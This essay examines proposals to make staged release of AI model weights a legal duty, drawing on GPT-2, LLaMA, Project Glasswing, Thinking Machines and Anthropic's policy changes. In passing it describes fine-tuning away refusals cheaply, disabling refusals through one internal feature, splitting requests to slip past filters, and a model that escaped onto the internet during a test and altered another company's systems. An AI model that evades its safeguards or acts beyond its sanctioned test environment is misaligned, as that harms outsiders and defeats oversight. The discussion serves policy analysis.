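# Making the staged release of AI models a legal duty

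## What is staged release, and what would it mean to require it by law?

Staged release means widening access to an artificial intelligence (AI) model step by step, with a decision before each step. In a typical sequence, people first use the model through the developer's servers, then vetted researchers get closer access, and finally the developer publishes the model for anyone to download. Companies have done versions of this by choice since 2019, when OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages. A staged-release law would make the sequence compulsory, and a developer could not take the next step until it had met a legal condition. As far as the public record shows, no government has yet imposed the full sequence.

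The last step releases the model's weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it responds. Anyone with the file of weights and enough computing power can run the model and also train it further, which practitioners call fine-tuning. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) separates the weights from a model's other ingredients, its datasets and code, and separates the model from the system around it. A chatbot product adds an interface, usage logs and often an external content filter. Some of what makes the product safe is therefore outside the weights and does not come with them.

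An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) prefer this term to "open source" because many supposedly open releases leave out the training data or the full code.

### The access ladder

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) did much to establish the idea that release is a matter of degree. It sorts the systems that developers publicised between 2018 and 2022 into six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, available through a cloud service or programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. The more open levels let outsiders audit and study more, but make risks harder for developers to control.

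Staged release fits slightly awkwardly as a level on that list, because staging is a way of moving between the other levels. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes release by who can access which part of a model, for what purposes, and how that changes over time. Staging concerns the last of these. OpenAI staged GPT-2 by size, publishing smaller versions first, whereas the laws at issue here would gradually widen access to a single model. The table shows what the developer keeps at each level.

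| Form of access | What outsiders get | What the developer can still see | What the developer can still change or revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| API access | Answers from a model on the developer's servers | Queries and accounts | Filters, rules, usage limits, the model itself, any account |
| Hosted fine-tuning | A customised copy that stays on the servers | The training examples and later queries | Which training jobs run, and access to the customised copy |
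| Researcher access on the developer's servers | Deeper tests than ordinary users can run | The researchers' activity | The tools, the terms, the access |
| Gated weights, or weights handed to researchers | The file, after an application or acceptance of terms | Who applied | Future applications only |
| Open weights | The file, for anyone | Nothing by default | Later versions, which users may ignore |

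An API (application programming interface) lets other programs send requests to a model. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes how OpenAI used one for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. The company sorted uses into those it considered generally safe (such as extracting keywords from a passage), those it forbade (such as spam), and those it judged case by case (such as writing social media posts). It could enforce these rules because it could monitor queries and block accounts. It could also cap the number of queries and change the rules later.

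With hosted fine-tuning, the customer supplies examples and the provider does the training. This loosens the provider's control somewhat. Toh and Jain (2026) note in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that researchers have used such a service to remove a closed model's trained refusals, but that a provider can detect the attempt and cut the customer off.

Researcher access covers two arrangements. In one, the weights stay with the developer. Shevlane suggests that a researcher could upload an analysis tool, which the developer would run on the model before sending back the results. In the other, the researcher receives a copy of the weights. Özcan and colleagues propose verified downloads for credentialed researchers, modelled on biomedical repositories such as the UK Biobank, which admit only trusted users and hold them to security standards.

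Gated weights work the same way for a wider group. Solaiman considers the gate unreliable as a technical mechanism, because researchers share within their circles and the releasing organisation cannot fully monitor whether an approved user has sent the file to someone else. Meta had this problem with its LLaMA model in 2023. Solaiman still considers the gate a useful barrier.

### Why publishing the weights differs in kind

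Shevlane calls the approaches in the upper rows of the table structured access, meaning controlled, arm's-length interaction with a model. The argument for it is that a model is both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which people can use. A developer can therefore let people use the model without letting them copy it.

Sharing the information selectively works badly. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft researchers who worried about offensive output and so published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either got no text or found substitute code online and could use the model without restriction, so withholding the code could not allow only the good uses.

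Structured access needs two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may do what with the model. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or rebuilding the model to escape the use controls. Publishing the weights removes the modification and reproduction controls, so users can then escape the use controls too. This can be cheap. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing.

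The developer also cannot reverse a decision to release open weights. Kapoor and colleagues note that it can ask distribution sites to stop offering the file, but existing copies survive and users can pass them from one computer to another. When a host fixes a flaw in a model on its own servers, every user gets the fix, whereas Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a fix to an open-weight model works only where downstream developers choose to adopt it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls this predicament the "irreversibility dilemma".

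Developers can keep some control over a model after releasing its weights. Companies that rent out computing for particular open models know which models they are running, so developers may be able to arrange some monitoring with them. Licenses can forbid certain uses, though Özcan and colleagues cite an allegation that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit prohibition. Engineers have also tried to build controls into the model file, for instance by encrypting weights so that the model performs well only with a secret key. Shevlane calls structured access on users' own machines an uphill struggle, and Tse and colleagues report that a few steps of fine-tuning can often undo the effects of current methods for making a model refuse requests or forget information.

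A developer can no longer revoke access to a model once the model file leaves its servers, which may happen well before anyone calls the model open. A statute that treated "researcher access" as a single stage would group access the developer can revoke with access it cannot.

Irreversibility makes a mistaken release worse, but it does not show that a given release is a mistake. Whether it is depends largely on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found the research insufficient to measure marginal risk for most kinds of misuse.

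### The six parts of a legal duty

To require staged release by law, a legislature would have to decide which models the duty covers, what the stages are, who decides whether and when a model moves between stages, what standard applies to that decision, how long a stage may last, and what happens after a breach.

A law requiring staged release would first have to define which models it covers, because most pose little risk. One possible measure is the computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*). Regulators can apply such a threshold before training begins, but it is coarse, and Toh and Jain warn that its link to capability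 drifts as algorithms improve. Tse and colleagues would look at capability directly and limit special scrutiny to open-weight models near the frontier in areas that matter for risk. The law would also need to say whether earlier evidence still counts if a company retrains a model partway through the staged release or connects it to new tools. Tse and colleagues would have developers re-test the affected components after any material change of this kind.

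It is not obvious what the stages should be or what order they should follow. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for the Chinese developer Z.AI, describe how vetted security partners tested its GLM-5.3 model first, with broader access and an API next and the full weights last. A legislature must also decide whether to permit a stage or require it. In its simplest form, the duty only caps access, so a developer could legally sell API access forever and never release the weights. But if the law relies on outside researchers for evidence, they need access to the model, and Shevlane suggests that governments could require a minimum level of it.

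Toh and Jain, writing about access tiers, list three options for who decides that also apply to staged release: developers classify their own models, regulators set thresholds in statute, or an independent body certifies the result. They favour the independent body. Gipiškis and colleagues give a reason not to leave the decision to the company. Deciding whether a risk is acceptable is partly a moral judgment, and they think neither the safety team nor its management should make it alone.

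The advancement test is the legal standard that a model must meet before it moves to the next release stage. It might set an absolute limit on dangerous capability, or it might look at marginal risk. It must also specify which version of the model to examine. Tse and colleagues argue that the relevant capability for an open-weight release is whatever a well-resourced downloader could extract by fine-tuning. This suggests safeguards-removed testing, in which the model is tested after someone has trained away its refusals. Under that approach, the same model can be fit for API access but unfit for open-weight release.

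Solaiman found no standard length for a stage and thought that substantial research on social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years. A law could set a minimum length to give defenders an adaptation period before everyone has the capability. It could also set a maximum, so that an authority cannot block a release by doing nothing. Under a default release rule, the developer could proceed once the authority had missed its deadline.

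Breaches of a staged-release law are hardest to remedy when a company has published a model's weights, because publication can't be undone. If a company opens its API too early, an authority can stop access by ordering it to close the service. If it publishes weights too early, a fine punishes the company but doesn't take the weights out of circulation. Tse and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own scheme, saying that when a released model later turns out to belong in their "red zone" of unacceptable risk, the response has to shift to the surrounding ecosystem. Regulators can usually recall an unsafe product, but they can't recall published weights, so the penalties in a staged-release law have to deter companies from publishing too early.

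### What the duty is not

A staged release requirement is easy to confuse with four other rules. A license to develop applies earlier, to whether a company may train the model. A disclosure duty requires the company to publish documents, such as test results, but leaves the release decision to the company. Solaiman's suggestion that regulation could mandate documentation and audits for high-risk releases comes close to this. A one-time government review gives a single answer before launch, with no chance to learn from limited use. A ban on open weights permanently rules out the most open stage of release. Toh and Jain's plan does this for the most capable systems, whose weights would not be publicly downloadable, and they say it is not a graduated release model.

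Under Tse and colleagues' scheme, developers publish green-zone models in full right away, release yellow-zone models in stages or through another restricted channel, and delay releasing red-zone models.

Whether a staged-release law differs much from a ban or a disclosure duty depends mostly on the test a model must pass to advance to the next stage. If no model could pass, the law would in effect be a ban. If a company could pass by filing the right papers, the law would amount to a disclosure duty with a delay.

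### One model, three stages

Suppose a statute requires any model trained with more than a set amount of computing to spend at least three months at the first stage of release, and a company's new model, Heron, exceeds that threshold. In January the company opens API access and hosted fine-tuning. In February its monitoring detects a group of accounts splitting requests for attack code into harmless-looking fragments. The company closes the accounts and changes its filter, and by the next morning the new filter applies to every user. It also rejects a fine-tuning job full of examples meant to train away the model's refusals.

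In April the authority lets thirty research groups in. They work on the company's servers, so the company can still withdraw their access. One group, from a public testing institute, examines a copy of Heron that has been trained not to refuse requests. Compared with the open-weight models already available, this copy adds little in biology, but it is far better at finding faults in one family of industrial controllers. The API stage probably could not have revealed this, because ordinary users had only used Heron with its safeguards on. The authority refuses to allow the third stage for now and warns the controllers' manufacturers, who spend five months issuing patches. A second test in November shows that most of the copy's advantage has gone.

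The company publishes the weights in December. In January a student discovers another way of splitting up requests, similar to the trick from the previous February. The company corrects the version on its own servers the same day and posts new weights. Thousands of copies of the December weights remain uncorrected, some already modified and passed on, and neither the company nor the authority has a list of who holds them. The authority can fine the company if it hid something in its application, but not if it complied fully with the statute.

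## What happened when developers staged releases voluntarily?

The best-documented voluntary staged release is OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI chose the stages, recruited the researchers who studied the model and decided each time whether to continue. It described the experience in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). Later cases are less well documented, and in one of them the developer had not planned a second stage.

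### GPT-2: four sizes in nine months

GPT-2 learned to predict the next word of a text by training on 8 million web pages. Given a prompt, it could continue in the same style for a page or more, although it sometimes described impossible things, such as fires burning under water. On subjects common in its training text, such as Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights.

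On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but released only a much smaller version, along with code for generating text. It withheld the training data, the training code and the larger models. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it did so because people could use such models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale, for instance in fake news stories or phishing emails. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It accepted that some researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped that fewer organisations would have the capability at first and that the field would have more time to discuss what such systems meant.

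Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described the reaction among academic language researchers as largely negative. Some thought GPT-2 was nothing special and suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, left open whether withholding the model was right, but objected to hinting at dangers without backing them up. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended withholding it, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that researchers had to consider how people would misuse what they released.

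The EFF had a point about the evidence. In February OpenAI offered sample texts and a list of conceivable abuses, but no measurement of how far readers believed the texts. It had not published a schedule either. OpenAI introduced the phrase "staged release" in May, when it revised its position on withholding the model, as MIT Technology Review reported. It described a gradual release of a family of models, with time after each stage to evaluate the effects. It also began sharing the two largest versions privately with partners in AI and security.

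| Month in 2019 | Version anyone could download | What OpenAI said at that step |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Possible misuse justified holding back the larger versions |
| May | 355 million | Riskier than the first version but much less so than the full one, and many groups could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | Partners were studying this version and the full one, and their findings could still change the plan |
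| November | About 1.5 billion | Readers found the text only slightly more credible than the previous version's, and there was no strong evidence of misuse |

(OpenAI's posts up to May count the first three versions as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters.)

### What OpenAI learned between the steps

OpenAI listed several factors it had weighed in its May decision, including how easily different users could get coherent text from each model size, how much human help that took, how soon others would build and publish something similar, and how much demand there was for good uses. It also considered signs of actual use and experts' guesses about uses that nobody could observe. It did not say how much each factor counted, and it said it was unsure about several of them.

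By August, four outside institutions were studying GPT-2. Cornell University studied whether readers fell for machine-written disinformation, and a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon worked on bias. The University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still recognise GPT-2's text after fine-tuning on a specialised subject.

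In the first Cornell result, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had used the model to produce the samples and periodically picked which ones to show, to imitate a real disinformation campaign, so the 72% reflects the model working with a human editor. OpenAI said findings like this made it more cautious about releasing language models in general.

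OpenAI said, however, that a later Cornell survey made it more inclined to release the full model. Respondents rated the credibility of text from three sizes of the model on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter version got 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI reasoned that the gain over the 774-million version seemed low, which was an early use of marginal risk as a reason to publish.

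However, the baseline for that comparison was OpenAI's own previous release. The increase from 6.07 to 6.72, which OpenAI had already made in August, was more than three times as large as the increase from 6.72 to 6.91. If a developer compares each model only with the last one it published, small increases can add up to a large one without any single comparison showing it. A statute that used marginal risk as its test for moving to the next stage would need to specify whether a company's own earlier releases belong in the baseline.

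The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on four ideological positions (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and showed that the resulting models could write propaganda for each. Detection software performed poorly on this text, though it could give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion. OpenAI reported this demonstrated misuse in the same post that announced the full release.

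Detection tools were not ready either. In August OpenAI estimated that a working detector would need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time, while existing methods reached only the low to mid 90s. Accuracy must be that high because there is so much genuine text. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of human-written posts would flag 50,000 in every million, compared with 1,000 at an error rate of 0.1%. By November OpenAI had its own detector, which caught about 95% of the full model's output, but it said this was too low to rely on the detector alone. It published the model's weights partly to help others build better detectors, and it acknowledged that releasing its own detector would also help people evade it.

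OpenAI searched for misuse of GPT-2 and found some discussion of using it for spam and phishing, but no code or instructions written for the purpose and no actual cases. The search could have missed misuse, because people ran the released versions on their own machines and OpenAI could learn only about uses that left some trace elsewhere. OpenAI said that it could not be aware of all threats.

The studies helped OpenAI understand the model better, but it is hard to find a decision that they changed. In August OpenAI said that a partner's finding, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could still alter its plan to release the full model within a few months. It then released the full model roughly on that schedule. Although other groups had published larger models by then, OpenAI said it had kept to its plan so that the community would have a test case of a complete staged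 release. OpenAI did not specify a result that would have stopped the release in any of its three public posts about it.

OpenAI also chose its own partners. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) raises the concern that outside auditors in this position may seem to risk their early access if they share unflattering results. It recommends that a neutral board decide who receives access. OpenAI did publicise Middlebury's unwelcome finding, so there is no sign of this problem with GPT-2, but the partners depended on OpenAI's goodwill.

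### Outsiders who built it themselves

By August, while OpenAI was still releasing GPT-2 in stages, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. Several developers followed OpenAI in limiting what they released. Hugging Face, which runs a popular site for sharing models, declined to release a large GPT-2 model, and the team that built GROVER, a similar system, withheld its large versions. AI21 Labs released only a version of its text generator that was about the size of the GPT-2 models already public.

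Two of the replications show how much this depended on individuals. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, trained his own 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 in about a week. Google let him use its specialised computing hardware for free under a research programme, and he spent 600 to 800 euros of his own money on other cloud resources. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he announced that he would publish the model on 1 July 2019 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

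People did argue with him, and he changed his mind. Tests run with OpenAI's help also showed that his model was much weaker than the original. It scored 43.79 against GPT-2's 18.67 on a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. In *Addendum* he explained that he would still withhold the model, because someone could use it to build a stronger one more quickly and because releasing it would undermine the argument he had come to accept.

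A few weeks later, two master's students at Brown University made the opposite choice and published the weights of their replication of GPT-2. They had no previous experience with language models, and they estimated the computing needed to train theirs at about $50,000. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, reported results similar to GPT-2's on most datasets. They reasoned that delaying release works only if a model is hard to reproduce, and they had just shown that GPT-2 was not. They also thought that large language models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text, so defenders needed them.

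OpenAI then published its own full model. The Brown release had already made public most of what OpenAI was withholding for the last stage, though OpenAI said only, in general terms, that motivated actors can replicate a language model that no one has released. Developers' restraint had lasted about six months. Leahy's case shows that it could extend to people with no commercial tie to OpenAI, but one group that disagreed was enough to end it.

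With hindsight, OpenAI's timing looks early. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) notes that a model of GPT-2's class now costs around $20 to train from scratch, and that much larger models are openly available. It quotes Jack Clark, one of the people behind the original decision, who reflects that someone who is right about a future development will probably still misjudge when it arrives. A law that sets its stages according to forecasts of harm could get the timing wrong in the same way.

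### How far GPT-2 is a precedent

OpenAI staged GPT-2 by size, so each public step released the weights of a different, larger model, and the company could not take any of them back. How people used the 355-million version was only indirect evidence about the 774-million version, which could do things the smaller one could not. On an access ladder, the API stage provides evidence about the same model that may later become public, but only with its safeguards on. The private sharing with partners, which produced the Cornell and Middlebury results, was the part of the GPT-2 release most like the ladder because those researchers could examine the full model before anyone else had it.

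Delay helps most when somebody can use the time to fix the problem. A software company can patch a flaw, but there was no similar fix for readers' willingness to believe a plausible article, and the detectors that might have helped were still inadequate when the nine months ended.

In 2022, Stability AI planned a staged release of its image generator, Stable Diffusion. It first let people use the model on a hosted service and intended to release the weights later. According to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release, so the company did not control when the second stage began.

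### LLaMA: a gate that lasted a week

Meta limited who could get its LLaMA language models instead of releasing them in stages. It announced the models on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, the largest with 65 billion parameters. Researchers applied through an online form, and Meta decided case by case whether to send them the weights. It invited applications from universities, governments, civil society and industrial laboratories, and the license allowed only non-commercial research. Meta wanted people without large computing budgets to be able to study problems such as bias and false statements. Its accompanying paper reported measurements of bias, toxicity and truthfulness but did not examine how someone might deliberately misuse the weights.

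On 3 March a user of the message board 4chan posted a BitTorrent link through which anyone could download LLaMA's weights. BitTorrent users pass pieces of a file to one another, so there was no central copy to remove. A week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published software that ran LLaMA on an ordinary laptop.

Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process, but said its strategy still balanced responsibility and openness. It also sent takedown requests to sites that hosted the files or tools for downloading them. In June, two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risk of misuse before the release.

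Meta decided which applicants could use the model, but it had announced no later stage that the researchers' findings could inform, and no date for deciding whether the weights were suitable for general release. The leak made the weights available to everyone, so Meta's voluntary restriction delayed general access by seven days. How a leak would affect a legal duty is a separate question.

When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, it allowed most commercial uses, citing demand for the first model, which had drawn more than 100,000 access requests. To get Llama 2, a user filled in a form, accepted a license and a list of prohibited uses, and received a download link that expired after 24 hours. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask for a separate license. The standard license let recipients pass the model on if they included the terms, and other people soon posted converted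 copies that anyone could download without seeing Meta's form.

Meta screened applicants for the original LLaMA by who they were and what they wanted the model for. From Llama 2 onwards, the access form mainly recorded that a user had agreed to the terms. That agreement gives Meta a contract it can cite and lets it grant different rights to different users. The 2024 license for Llama 3.2, for example, withheld rights to its image-reading models from people and companies based in the European Union. But the form does little to keep the model file from anyone who wants it.

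Meta had better evidence by the time it released the conversational version of Llama 2. Before release, it had more than 350 people try to provoke harmful answers, and it used the results to train the model further. This improved the model's refusals, but anyone who downloaded the model could cheaply train them away.

### Project Glasswing: defenders first

In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that its new model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and web browser. The model had also written working attack code without human guidance. Anthropic responded with Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of trusted organisations early access so they could prepare defences before the model reached the public.

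Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the source of this account, compares the arrangement to responsible disclosure in computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells the vendor privately, so the vendor has time to fix it before it becomes public. Glasswing applies the same idea to a tool that finds large numbers of flaws.

Anthropic's staged release differs from the GPT-2 release in two ways that matter for a statute. First, Anthropic staged one model by who could use it, and it could withdraw the defenders' access because they received the model's answers rather than its weights. Second, organisations with early access could use the waiting time to look for weaknesses in their own software and repair them.

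Anthropic made the decision itself, based on its own findings about what the model could do. The model was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, so Anthropic started with the people who could fix them. Thinking Machines does not describe what these defenders found, or whether their work affected Anthropic's next decision. Glasswing is therefore evidence that a developer can run a stage for defenders, but much weaker evidence about how to tell when such a stage has achieved its purpose. It also covers only the lower part of the ladder, since a plan to move from restricted to public use need not involve publishing weights.

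### Thinking Machines' published stages

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company led by Mira Murati, has described something much closer to the full ladder. Murati was at OpenAI when it withheld GPT-2, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*. Her company released its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026, but suggested no general commitment to openness for later models. Axios thought the company might decide case by case, opening models only when the risks look manageable.

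Under the company's scheme, defenders first use the model through an API to find and patch weaknesses. Vetted defenders then get hosted fine-tuning to build their own protective tools. Thinking Machines cites the team that won a US government cybersecurity contest with a model fine-tuned to find and repair software flaws. Vetted safety researchers get white-box access, so they can examine the model's internal workings as well as its answers. The general public gets monitored use before any release of the weights.

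The case for the white-box stage rests on earlier open releases. Because researchers had open weights to study, they discovered that trained refusals are so shallow that altering a single internal feature can switch them off. A staged scheme that denied researchers access to a model's internals until the last step would lose this kind of knowledge when it is most useful. This is one of the better arguments for requiring a researcher stage rather than just allowing one.

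Thinking Machines says that the stages are not a fixed sequence ending in open weights. At each step, the company would choose the most open option that the evidence supports. A model that it holds back today could become safer to release later as defences improve, even if the model doesn't change. The company also recognises a problem that a statutory scheme would also face. Defenders learn by working with capable models, but widening access also gives more people the chance to misuse them, and if the stages move too slowly, what the defenders learn will be out of date.

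Inkling did not go through these stages. Thinking Machines made its weights available for download on launch day, alongside hosted fine-tuning on Tinker, the company's customisation service. After its own tests and those of four outside organisations, the company had decided that the weights were unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. The outside testers' early access was the only stage before public release. This is a defensible reading of the scheme for a model behind the frontier, since full release was the most open option that the evidence supported. However, Inkling's release does not show how the stages would work for a model dangerous enough to need them.

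The scheme also still lacks rules for moving between stages. Thinking Machines says it has yet to settle what evidence should justify each move, how to treat uncertainty, which changes in capability or accessibility should pause progress, and how to measure whether defenders are ready. It plans to publish criteria for access and conditions for stopping as it learns from Inkling and later models. Until then, the company can decide that a model has met the standard and no outsider can check, as was the case with OpenAI in 2019. A legislature could copy the order of the stages, but it would have to write its own test for moving between them.

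## Why might a law be needed, and what would it cost?

The developers in these cases held back their models by choice and could have released them at any time. Supporters of a legal duty think voluntary restraint is too weak a protection, mainly because of the incentives companies face. Most opponents accept that some releases could be dangerous, but object that a law would burden the many people who use open models for ordinary purposes. Some also doubt that staging achieves much.

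### Who pays when a release goes wrong

A company that publishes a model early can gain users, publicity and sales of other products. Özcan and colleagues note that some developers give away one kind of AI to increase demand for something else they sell. If an attacker uses the model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear most of the loss. Economists call this an externality, because the loss falls on people who had no part in the decision to publish.

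Suppose publishing a model's weights would earn a company $200 million but carry a 1% chance of enabling an attack that does $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, five times the company's gain. If the company would bear only 5% of the damage, through lawsuits and lost customers, its own expected cost is $50 million, so it could expect to profit from publishing too early even if it estimated the risk correctly.

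A company also collects little of the benefit that strangers get from a free model, so it may publish too little. In *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, criticizes the leading American laboratories for not opening even their older models. It would offer them protection from antitrust law if they committed to regular open releases, each after an independent risk evaluation. These effects on outsiders are a reason not to leave the decision wholly to the company, but an outside decision-maker might want some models published sooner.

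A 2026 accident shows how AI models can harm outsiders, though it did not involve published weights. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, Mark MacCarthy (2026) describes how a testing contractor's setup error let Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 get onto the internet during a cybersecurity test, and the model altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, nearly four weeks after it opened the model to the public through an API.

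Developers also judge similar models by different standards. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel compare three releases from 2025. OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss for extra testing, fine-tuned a copy to perform malicious tasks, and published the model after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing ones. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. They may also have judged their releases safe, but outsiders had to trust that judgment. Özcan and colleagues write that without substantial progress on safeguards and standards, each new open-weight model is "another uncontrolled experiment on the public".

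Their longer report, *Beyond the Binary*, gives a similar example. Anthropic warned that its Opus 4 model might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek openly published a model that scored higher on general benchmarks. This doesn't show that DeepSeek's model was equally dangerous, because general benchmarks don't measure help with weapons. But Anthropic hadn't disclosed its tests or thresholds, so nobody else could apply them to DeepSeek's model.

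### Anthropic's dropped promise

A cautious company can also lose ground to its competitors. Two companies might both prefer that neither release a model before its safeguards are ready, yet each might release early because it expects the other to. Anthropic gave a similar reason when it weakened its safety promise.

In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many people took this to mean that it would pause if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped the promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies this by arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. Semafor quoted an executive as saying it made no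 sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead. The second is when every competitor with a comparable model has strong safeguards, in which case Anthropic would wait until its own were as good. It makes no such promise for when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when it would lose the most by pausing.

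The earlier promise was also less firm than it sounded. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, point to an escape clause in a footnote to that promise. At first the clause covered only an extreme emergency, but a later version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund already thought the company was unlikely to pause, and they came to see dropping the promise as better than keeping one that Anthropic would not follow. They note that the change left Anthropic's existing safeguards in place and added regular public reports on risk.

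They also describe a flaw in the old system. Reaching a capability threshold would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare that it had reached one. A legal duty would create the same incentive if it began when a company reported a dangerous capability, so someone other than the company would need to measure the capability.

Anthropic could also change its own promise. Its board can amend the policy after consulting a separate trust, and by July 2026 the company had revised it four more times. Legislatures weaken laws too, but a company cannot weaken a law on its own. The episode is evidence only about voluntary promises in general, because Anthropic keeps its weights private and the promise concerned training and deployment.

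Later in 2026, however, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The announcement came on 30 November, eleven days after the company's stock-market debut. Anthropic also delayed training its latest model by at least six weeks, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In September, OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Companies can evidently hold back despite competition. But Anthropic chose the length of its own delay and could not bind anyone else to it, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing in the essay announcing the delay.

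### What supporters of compulsion propose

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless work while missing the real dangers. Anthropic backed disclosure laws instead. By June 2026 he thought disclosure was no longer enough and supported binding rules, largely because Claude Mythos Preview had shown how much damage a model could do to computer security.

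He now compares advanced models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they fly. Models trained with more than a set amount of computing would have to be tested by a qualified third party for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or deter deployment if it found the risk unacceptable, but only on those four grounds and with protections against political favouritism.

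A month later, Amodei had to explain how this applied to open weights. US officials were considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, and Nvidia and other technology companies backed a letter urging policymakers not to restrict open models. Anthropic declined to sign it, as Quartz (2026) reported, and some people accused the company of wanting a ban to protect its business. In a statement Anthropic published, Amodei replied that the company had never advocated a ban, and he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

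Amodei thinks open weights can carry more risk, but that banning American businesses from using them would not address it, since people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and would use the results to judge whether a particular open model is more dangerous.

This is a single test before release, so it would become part of a staged-release law only if the authority tested separately for each kind of access.

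Anthropic's draft bill would let the government stop a model only if it posed an imminent risk of causing $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court in Washington to act. An imminence requirement suits a hosted service, which a court can shut down when danger appears, but it is a poor fit for open weights because the authority has to act before publication, when any attack may still be months away.

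MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, also opposes banning open-weight models as a class, but he goes further in wanting mandatory reviews to cover them and the government to bar any model that fails. The Trump administration's voluntary review programme apparently leaves open models out. Meta plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy thinks it makes no sense to exempt it from the testing that its closed predecessor needed.

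MacCarthy answers two common objections. The first is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. He replies that people can also defeat a closed model's safeguards, by fine-tuning the model or training a new one on its answers. This is only partly convincing, since a provider can catch such attempts on its own servers. A better reply is to test the model with its safeguards removed. The second objection is that nobody can enforce a ban on a file. MacCarthy points out that most people get weights from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and American law can reach both. He accepts that it cannot easily reach offshore facilities, a problem that foreign releases make worse.

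Özcan and colleagues come closest to proposing staged release. They would let developers release a model more openly the better its safety has been demonstrated. Most models would stay open, and those that exceed a risk threshold but have clear scientific value would be available through restricted channels. They accept that some future models might never qualify for open release. They do not call for an immediate statute, and expect standards to develop through both voluntary efforts and binding law.

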